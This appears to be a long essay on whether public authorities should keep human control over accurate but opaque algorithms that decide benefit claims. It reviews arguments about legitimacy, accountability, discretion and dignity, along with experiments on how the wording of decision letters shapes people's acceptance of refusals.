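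## Reasons for human control that do not depend on accuracy

The first premise of the argument from better performance is that human control is worth having only for the errors it prevents. If this is right, an authority whose system made hardly any mistakes would have no good reason to keep paying supervisors to test for them, or to keep hearing appeals.

To test that premise, suppose an authority has a system that decides every benefit claim and gets one in 1,000 wrong. The authority's best official gets one in 50 wrong. The system is a black box that gives no reasons, and nobody can work out why it decided a particular claim as it did.

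Even appeals would do little for accuracy here. The system makes 10 errors in 10,000 claims. If 300 people appeal and the system was wrong about six of them, reviewers who catch half of those errors and wrongly overturn 1 percent of the correct decisions would fix three errors and introduce about three new ones. Anyone who still thinks claimants should be able to appeal must have a reason other than accuracy.

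### What claimants lose when people decide

If the authority left the 10,000 claims to its best official, 200 would be decided wrongly instead of 10. Anyone who supports human decision-making for reasons other than accuracy has to explain why 190 more claimants should receive the wrong answer.

Coglianese and Lai argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) that government already runs on human algorithms, by which they mean the workings of officials' brains and the procedures of legislatures, courts and agencies. These are also opaque and prone to bias. Officials forget things, get tired and have racial prejudices, and groups of officials fall into groupthink. Human algorithms are also slow. Coglianese and Lai's summary of their argument, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), mentions that the US tax service estimated a backlog of up to 35 million returns in early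 2022 and planned to hire as many as 10,000 people to work through it.

Coglianese and Lai want agencies to compare a machine with the existing human process case by case and choose whichever works better. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, consider this kind of reasoning far too optimistic for decisions about people, but the machine does better by assumption in the example. More importantly, Coglianese and Lai also want agencies to plan for accountability and involve the public in designing and overseeing the systems. If those conditions matter for reasons beyond catching errors, their case for automation does not need the first premise.

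A bad decision may also wrong the person it affects. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) defends a "competence principle", which holds that it is unjust to take away someone's liberty or property by force, or to change her prospects significantly, as a result of a decision made incompetently or by incompetent people. Brennan uses the principle to argue that ignorant voters should lose the vote, but he also applies it to bureaucrats and judges. One of his reasons is that careless decisions expose people to undue risk. A doctor who chooses a drug because its name appears in a bowl of alphabet soup has done wrong, even if the drug turns out to be the right one.

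So a claimant can complain if the authority leaves her claim to an official who decides badly. It is less clear that she can complain about a good official merely because a machine would have done better. The principle requires competence, and an official who errs once in 50 claims is competent. The principle also applies to each decision separately. If a jury decides many cases well and one irrationally, Brennan thinks the defendant in that one case may reject the verdict. The black box easily passes a test of undue risk, but the authority can show the claimant only how well the system did on other people's claims.

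Preferring human decisions can still lead to worse results. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Aziz Huq, 2020) reports that the city gave in to pressure from residents, and that the people who then chose the sites found defective pipes far less often. Reasons for human control must either justify such losses or support a form of control that avoids them.

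### Who may decide

The philosopher David Estlund thinks the case for rule by the knowledgeable rests on a fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). If knowing best were enough, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else if Catholicism were true. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, adds that even a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent. Few citizens have consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. He argues that people with a wide range of reasonable views must be able to accept that basis.

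The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us". The philosopher Mulligan objects that Estlund's test is too strict, because reasonable people could also reject democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Accuracy still matters to Estlund. He argues that a jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, but only because trials are fairly good at separating the guilty from the innocent. A coin toss would be just as fair, but nobody would have a duty to respect the result.

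His objection is weaker against a benefits system, because anyone can look at the system's test results and reasonable people would have less to dispute than they do about religion. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that an expert's directives carry authority only if people can identify and follow them more reliably than they can judge the matter themselves. A published error rate of one in 1,000 would do much to meet that condition.

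A system's error rate does not show who gave its owners the power to decide benefit claims. If accuracy were enough, any company that built an accurate system could legitimately set people's benefits. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that other writers on automated decisions make roughly this mistake. Some treat accuracy, efficiency, expertise or fairness as sources of legitimacy, although these concern how someone uses power rather than who is entitled to it. Others equate legitimacy with public acceptance, which can be misplaced, as it was with Enron and Volkswagen before their misconduct came out.

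Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who spends on impulse and invests badly. You might manage her money far better, but that does not entitle you to take it over. The comparison is a little weaker than it seems, because your friend has a right to run her own finances, whereas a claimant has no right to set her own benefit. Somebody else has to set it, and accuracy is a good reason for parliament to choose one decision-maker over another, but the choice still belongs to parliament.

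They also accept that an authority with a legitimate power does not need new permission each time it uses that power. It does need permission when automation changes the power itself or brings in new decision-makers, such as a supplier who settles policy questions while designing the software. They favour democratic authorisation but do not expect voters to settle technical questions. Parliament, for example, decides who may sell insurance and forbids discrimination, but lets insurers set premiums. It could authorise a benefits system in the same way.

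The need for authorisation calls for system supervision, including the power to withdraw permission. Case review would add no further authority, because an official who checks a claim gets her power from the same law. Authorisation does not require anyone to understand the model's logic, but citizens must be able to find out who approved the system and within what limits. Some limits are hard to enforce on a black box. Auditors can check whether it refuses more women than men, but if parliament forbade it to consider a claimant's past political activity, auditors would have to test for every possible trace of that activity in her file.

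### Who answers for a decision

When the system wrongly refuses someone, she may want a person who has to account for the decision, put it right and perhaps face a penalty. A low error rate does not provide such a person. An official could sign each decision, but this remedy can easily go wrong.

In March 1979 a valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters where the accident began, but within two weeks a front-page headline mainly blamed human error. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operators to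 the part of a car that crumples in a crash. They had limited control over the plant, but they took the blame, which protected the reputation of the system around them.

A plan in Nevada could put officials in a similar position. An AI tool would read the transcript and evidence from a dispute over unemployment benefits and recommend a ruling. A human referee who agrees would only have to sign it. A referee who disagrees would have to rewrite it, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. The aim is to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, according to a passage quoted in AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). The ruling would carry the referee's name, even though five minutes is hardly enough to reconsider three hours' worth of material.

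Blame should instead fall on the people who had power over the system. In the example, the minister or agency head who adopted it can answer for that choice, for the tests that preceded it and for how long a known fault continued. The supplier can answer for the design. This is a reason to have named people supervise the system, with records of what they knew, rather than rely on routine signatures.

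Supervisors cannot answer every complaint this way. Suppose the system finds that 500 people owe the authority money. Officials find evidence in 490 of the files, but no payslip or date to support the other ten claims. Given its record, the system is probably right about nearly all of those ten too. If only errors mattered, the authority should collect all 500 debts. But it would then be taking money from ten people without being able to tell them what they had been overpaid for, and they would have no way to reply. Dropping the ten demands would cost the public some money it was probably owed. Anyone who thinks the authority should still drop them rejects the first premise.

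That judgement supports a narrow kind of case review before an authority takes money away. The official would check only whether the authority has grounds that it can state and defend, without trying to outguess the system. The authority would have to justify each demand but would not have to explain the model.

### When a rule misfires

Suppose the law ends the benefit of anyone who fails to return a form within a month, and a claimant misses the deadline because she is in intensive care. Under that rule, the system is correct to stop her payments. Accuracy measures how well a decision fits a standard, so a more accurate system would apply the rule more reliably. An official with discretion could see that the rule's purpose, presumably to keep records up to date, gives no reason to punish someone who was too ill to return the form.

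An official's discretion helps a person only if the law allows it. A statute that permits no exceptions binds officials as well as algorithms. If the statute excuses anyone with a "good reason", that exception is part of the standard, and an algorithm may apply it better than officials do. The case for human discretion is therefore strongest in situations that nobody foresaw, because there are no past decisions for an algorithm to learn from.

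Huq's main evidence against discretion comes from American criminal courts. Federal judges once had to follow a simple formula in the sentencing guidelines. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the formula advisory, and differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq treats this as a warning about adding human judgement to an algorithm. He also points out that where a law lists every relevant fact in advance, any other facts a claimant raises cannot change the result.

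The sentencing figures are a good reason not to let every caseworker waive rules as she sees fit. They count less against a single appeal body that publishes its exceptions, so that the next person whose form is late because of intensive care is treated the same way. Huq himself thinks machines should not make ethical judgements, and he accepts that leaving some questions open to people can let the law adapt. Whether illness should excuse a late form is one such question when the law does not address it.

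Discretion mostly requires appeals, and supervisors who notice when exceptions accumulate and ask parliament to change the rule. The authority must also say which rule it applied and to which facts, but the claimant and the appeal body do not need to know how the system made its calculations. If the claimant is told only that her benefit has stopped, neither she nor the appeal body can tell that the deadline caused it.

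### Dignity and the right to a human decision

Some people think that a person should decide important matters about another person, whatever the error rate. European law partly supports this idea by restricting fully automated decisions. One argument for human control is that the state must not treat people as mere objects. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on that principle in 2006 when it struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked planes.

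Huq doubts that human decisions are more dignified than automated ones. A claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. People on benefits suffer from stigma, and an impersonal system might spare them some of it. He suspects that the wish for human contact is partly habit, and that the next generation may not share it. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese agrees and notes that customers who have needed eBay's automated tool for settling disputes are more likely to return to the site than those who never had a dispute. He thinks people may one day demand a right to have a machine decide.

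These points are strong against a right to human contact but weaker against the wish to be heard, as one of Huq's own examples shows. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Taylor needed somebody willing to consider that the record might be wrong more than she needed sympathy.

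Huq argues that authorities should repair the system instead of giving everyone like Taylor a human review. People with weak cases will appeal too, and money and education may predict who appeals more accurately than the merits of the case do. He proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would require sound data and respect for due process, privacy and equality. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, likewise concludes that the existing right has failed on every rationale offered for it, and looks for other legal ways to support human agency. The right could still spread. Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the things that have justified new human rights in practice, alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem.

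In the example, however, the system is already about as well calibrated as it could reasonably be, and it still makes the wrong decision about ten people in 10,000. Telling one of them that the system is excellent on average would not address her complaint. Appeals there corrected about as many errors as they caused, so their only overall drawback was their expense, and even a modest interest in being heard is enough to justify them. The authority can reduce the advantage of richer claimants by making appeals free and offering help with them. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) defends such an individual right, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for whole systems.

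The right to be heard supports appeals but not case review, because an official who only checks a file before the decision does not hear from the person affected. A hearing also requires the authority to give reasons for its decision, but not to explain the model.

### Keeping the power to change course

Suppose the authority has used the system for ten years. None of its staff has decided a claim in that time, and only the supplier can maintain the software. Parliament then changes the terms on which people who care for a relative qualify. The system learned from decisions under the old law, and there are none yet under the new one. The authority cannot apply the new law until somebody makes those decisions, and the system's low error rate did not measure this risk. Crootof (2019), writing about courts, calls the danger "technological–legal lock-in" in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal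 Lock-In*.

Dependence on a supplier also moves power to unelected people. Lazar observes that a single person could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The head of the company that sells COMPAS can now do so by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Britain's trial chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, uses ChatGPT to answer questions about government services. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that this gives OpenAI a worrying degree of control over how the public deals with the state.

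Keeping officials in practice would cost money, but it need not give any claimant a worse decision. Officials can decide a sample of claims to check the system without their decisions taking effect. When the law changed, they would also supply the first examples of decisions under the new law. One could still object that authorities already depend on payroll software and the electricity grid.

Huq shares the concern about concentrated power but doubts that individual rights do much to address it. People who separately contest their own decisions cannot change the terms on which a government deals with a supplier, which is a reason to rely on system supervision for this problem. Supervisors need the authority to switch the system off and enough trained staff to make that a realistic option.

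Explainability is useful for this purpose but not strictly necessary. If the authority used a glass-box system, its own analysts could see which parts reflected the old law, and another company could rebuild the system from the published weights. With a black box, the authority would need a contract from the start that gave it the training data and the right to change suppliers.

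## What makes people accept an algorithm's decision

An authority could give the claimant every safeguard she is entitled to and still fail to convince her that it has the right to stop her rent money, while another could convince her with only a well-written letter. Governments care about perceived legitimacy because forcing decisions on an unwilling public is expensive, and researchers have studied what produces it.

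### Reasons or full disclosure

In a sketch from the British comedy show *Little Britain*, an official types a claimant's details into her computer, waits and announces, "Computer says no." *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, 2020) argues that the sketch is funny because people expect officials to give reasons they could accept. If the official turned the screen to show the claimant an inscrutable decision forest, she would disclose far more, but the scene would be even more absurd.

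De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht argue that an authority that wants people to accept an algorithm's decisions should usually choose "transparency in rationale" over full transparency. Transparency in rationale would mean explaining the reasons for a decision in plain language and saying who is accountable for it. Full transparency would mean opening up the meetings where officials set a system's goals, the programmers' discussions, the training data and the source code.

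The paper disputes supporters' claims that full transparency makes officials behave better, helps people understand decisions, gives them a sense of control and strikes them as fair. Officials who deliberate in public may posture, or avoid asking the "stupid" questions that a complicated system requires. A citizen who receives the code and the data will struggle to find the part that matters, and may suspect that the real code is somewhere else. If she sees how officials actually work, she may be disappointed, since even good offices muddle through. Short justifications let her react when something is plainly wrong without constantly monitoring the authority. Auditors and researchers should still have fuller access.

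By its own account, the paper's analysis relies on many assumptions and guesses. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, is also concerned with what people believe but is more critical of opacity, which he calls a "legitimacy defect". He argues that if people cannot tell why a system acted, even its correct decisions look arbitrary to them, so a perfectly benevolent AI could still face a crisis of legitimacy.

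Where authorities cannot explain the mechanics of an output, Abiri would accept substitutes: published principles on what the system is for and what it will not do, short letters of reasons for serious decisions, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. He also wants the rules to come from institutions the public already recognises, and the reasons to take a form that people in the country concerned find credible.

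In practice the two proposals are similar, since both would send the claimant a letter she can understand, without the neural network's weights. But Abiri supports his view partly with Lazar's argument that authorities owe people explanations. That argument is about what people are entitled to, so it cannot show what they will believe when they don't get an explanation, which experiments can test.

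### Experiments with refusals

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared how making an algorithm accessible and explaining it affect trust. The two scenarios were a visa refusal, which leaves officials little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, which leaves them more. Explanation affected trust more than access did, and part of this effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker. But the effects were not robust across the two scenarios, so an authority cannot assume that an explanation that works for visas will work for fraud checks.

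Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested the wording of decision letters on 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education. Everyone read about three applicants: an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother looking for a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate applying for a master's course in psychology. Each participant saw one of five kinds of letter, either signed by an official or stating that the decision was fully automated. Participants then rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment on a seven-point scale.

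The table gives the wording for the daycare case and the average rise in fairness across all three cases, compared with a letter that contained only the decision.

| What the letter added | Official's decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The authority had followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria for allocating places | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria, and that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
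| The criteria, and that the centres she chose had no free place | +0.82 | +1.22 |

When no reasons were given, participants rated automated decisions 0.58 points less fair than officials' decisions. When decisions came with reasons about the individual case, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. It was no longer statistically significant in the university and refugee cases, but a gap of 0.26 to 0.36 points remained in the daycare case. The study's estimates also imply that participants rated an automated decision with the fullest reasons about 0.6 points fairer than an official's decision with none.

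These results support the two proposals for letters of reasons, but they don't show whether people want an explanation or a justification, because a full daycare centre both causes and justifies the refusal. With a black-box system the two can differ. For example, the system might make a finding because of someone's postcode, when their payslips happen to support it. Henning and Langenbach acknowledge that their criteria were clear and led directly to the outcome, and that results might differ for decisions involving discretion or mere correlations.

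Other research is less encouraging about explanations. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments and concluded there may be no best way to explain an algorithm's decision. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes one study in which transparency made an algorithm seem fairer and another in which the degree of transparency made no significant difference. When people saw several styles of explanation, comparisons with similar cases made decisions seem less fair.

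Some of this variation probably comes from the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American experiment in which people judged algorithms and managers about equally fair at scheduling work, but thought algorithms less fair at hiring. A benefits office does both kinds of work, since it calculates payments and judges whether an illness excuses a late form. According to the same review, the evidence on perceived fairness comes almost entirely from Western democracies.

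*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, a study of 1,921 people in 20 countries, found that people who understood statistics better trusted algorithms less for high-stakes decisions. They may have known more about what can go wrong. Educating the public may therefore not make people more accepting of these decisions.

### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

People may ask for explanations because they lose nothing by asking. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. The researchers first asked representative samples in the United States and Britain how important it was that an AI system be explainable even if it was accurate, and the average answers were about 3.7 out of 5. Explanations mattered most to participants when the stakes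 were high or the system was allocating something scarce. It made no significant difference whether the AI decided by itself or only advised a person.

The researchers then made people choose between accuracy and explainability. In the largest study, 1,344 Americans considered AI systems for tasks such as allocating vaccines and reviewing insurance claims, and moved a slider between a "completely accurate" system that nobody could explain and a "completely explainable" one that was not accurate at all. On average they leaned towards accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They leaned slightly further that way when the stakes were high, although in the earlier studies high stakes had made people value explanations more.

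But hardly anyone would want a useless system to allocate vaccines, however clear its workings. An authority is more likely to have to choose between a black box that ranks claims correctly 92 percent of the time and a glass box that is correct 90 percent of the time. The slider cannot show which of these two systems people would prefer. Nussberger and colleagues also concede that they defined accuracy in terms of avoiding mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

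*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on citizens' juries, in which members of the public discuss a question before answering it. The jurors put less weight on explanations in health care than elsewhere, where they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy. They thought explanations could help people improve their future prospects and help officials find bias. The difference between health care and other settings fits Lazar's point that patients and doctors usually want the same thing, while a claimant and the office investigating her do not.

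### Whose acceptance the surveys measure

Most people surveyed about welfare algorithms will never depend on them. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared claimants with everyone else in three studies with 3,249 participants. In the first two, people chose between a public servant and an AI program that was usually faster but wrongly rejected more applicants. To get a decision one week sooner, Americans would accept a rise in wrongful rejections of 2.4 percentage points on average, and people in Britain would accept 5 points.

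On a scale from 0 to 100, claimants in both countries were nearly 6 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. When non-claimants tried to answer as claimants would, they overestimated that willingness by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, even though the British participants could earn money for accurate guesses. British claimants, by contrast, predicted non-claimants' answers without significant error. These differences are modest, but they mean that ministers cannot safely rely on the general public, or on their own sympathy, to learn what claimants would accept.

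Some of the British participants also read that claimants could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but it did not significantly change their preferences. *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a summary by the Max Planck Society, describes a slight increase in trust, but an effect that small could easily be due to chance. The finding weakens the case for spending money on appeals to gain acceptance, but not the case for appeals as a way to correct errors or hear the person affected.

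### What invented cases cannot show

The people who rated the daycare letters were not looking for daycare, so they lost nothing when the authority refused. They had no papers of their own that might contradict the letter, and because the researchers had written the reasons, they had little cause to ask whether those reasons were true. Their ratings also don't show how they would have acted. Someone whose rating rises from 3 to 4 might still appeal, refuse to pay or vote against the government.

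The ratings also don't separate questions that philosophers treat as distinct. Participants' scores for the fairness of the decision and the fairness of the treatment had a correlation of 0.88, so people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. Neither score directly measures whether participants thought the authority had the right to decide.

The evidence from real applicants is less clear. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that Canada's immigration department uses to sort visitor visa applications. The system is a decision tree, a glass-box model, and the department published an assessment of its impact. When reviewers suggested trying neural networks and random forests, the department kept its decision trees because they were easier to explain. The system can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse an application.

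The researchers collected 3,227 posts from Reddit forums about immigration to Canada and closely read the small share that dealt with these visas. They found applicants trying to work out the rules from one another's refusals. One poster said a friend had declared C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours in Canada and was refused for insufficient assets. Others advised applicants to prove they owned property, or wondered whether an American visa would speed up the process.

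People who post on a forum after a refusal are not typical applicants, but their questions show that a readable model and a published assessment may do little for someone who receives a vague letter. The assessment gave few details about which facts the system used, and in any case an officer had decided to refuse the application. The man with the layover needed a better statement of reasons, which an explanation of the decision tree would not have given him.

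Interviews can also reveal motives that a rating scale misses. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), people took part in group decisions supported by AI. Whether they were willing to abide by a result depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent, and several did not think a bare majority was reason enough. But one participant admitted that they trusted the process when a proposal passed and questioned its legitimacy when one failed.

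### When a persuasive explanation wins acceptance for a bad decision

Henning and Langenbach's most worrying result is that the sentence about "applicable regulations" made decisions seem fairer, though it tells the reader nothing about her case. An authority could add it to every letter it sends, including those that convey mistaken decisions. In the university case, when an official had made the decision, the sentence made it seem about as fair as reasons about the individual applicant did.

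An honest explanation can also make people less willing to accept a decision. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports a hiring experiment in which some participants read that a decision was based on the applicant's gender, some that it was based on experience, and some read no explanation. Those who read that it was based on gender judged it less fair than either of the other groups did. The effect was large, with the explanation accounting for about a third of the variation in the ratings (partial eta squared of 0.33). Participants were right to object to discrimination, but an employer or authority that cared only about acceptance would learn from this result to hide a bad reason or give a better one instead.

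De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht answer this objection, which economists call window-dressing, with research on lobbyists in the European Union, who had to offer serious arguments even behind closed doors. They infer that the duty to give justifications has a good chance of keeping officials mindful of the public. But the research doesn't show that the arguments people give are the ones that moved them. And a program that writes letters after another system has decided is under no social pressure to offer serious arguments.

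An authority could mislead claimants without intending to. In a made-up example, it refuses 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly, and tests two refusal letters. The first lists the dates and amounts on file, and 200 of the people wrongly refused spot the mistake and win an appeal. The second is warmer and vaguer, and only 100 do. With the second letter, appeals fall and satisfaction may well rise, so a manager would probably choose it. Another 100 people would then go without money the law entitles them to.

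Language models strengthen the temptation because they can write a fluent, personal letter for every refusal at little cost, whether or not the letter explains the decision faithfully. Pamuk argues that explanations can leave citizens dependent on the experts and officials who provide them. That dependence is most dangerous when the letter gives the claimant nothing she can check herself.

Officials can also get people to accept a decision by saying that a complex algorithm made it. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case where administrators received Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers. Those responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula written by hand. People who are willing to give up explanations for accuracy may be too quick to believe such an excuse.

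### Acceptance as evidence of legitimacy

Some philosophers give public attitudes a role in legitimacy itself. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which makes that attitude reasonable. A police force or court is trustworthy if it is competent and if its rules and incentives reliably make it do what people depend on it to do. To be fully trustworthy, it must also give people adequate reason to believe that it meets these conditions. An opaque algorithm can weaken a court's trustworthiness even if it predicts better than the judge, because defendants have less evidence that the court is treating them properly.

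The paper argues that legitimacy weakens as trust and trustworthiness erode. It accepts that a trustworthy institution could become illegitimate because citizens did not trust it, whatever their reason. That is hard to believe if the reason is a false rumour. But even this view does not help an authority that wins trust with misleading letters, since it would be trusted without being trustworthy. Stone and Mittelstadt's charge that writers mistake acceptance for legitimacy applies fully to such an authority.

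People's acceptance of a decision is better evidence that it is correct if they would have rejected a wrong one. An authority could test for this with closed cases, including some that officials later found had been decided wrongly. It would show volunteers the decision letters and whatever the claimants knew at the time, such as the date on a receipt. Suppose volunteers accept 70 percent of the correct decisions and 40 percent of the wrong ones with one style of letter, and 85 percent and 80 percent with another. The second style wins more acceptance, but only the first helps people much in telling correct decisions from wrong ones.

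A test like this could show that a letter helps people judge individual decisions. It could not show that the authority had permission to use the system, or that the system selected people for investigation fairly, because the letters contain no information about either. People's acceptance would count in favour of the whole scheme only if they knew its purpose, its error rates and who is harmed by its errors. The sample would also need to include enough claimants for researchers to report their answers separately.

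Objections to an algorithm deserve attention even when they come from a small group. The Participation Council's case against Smart Check included an argument about proportionality, which Amsterdam could have examined before it piloted the model on real applicants, although the council's opposition did not prove that the model was illegitimate.
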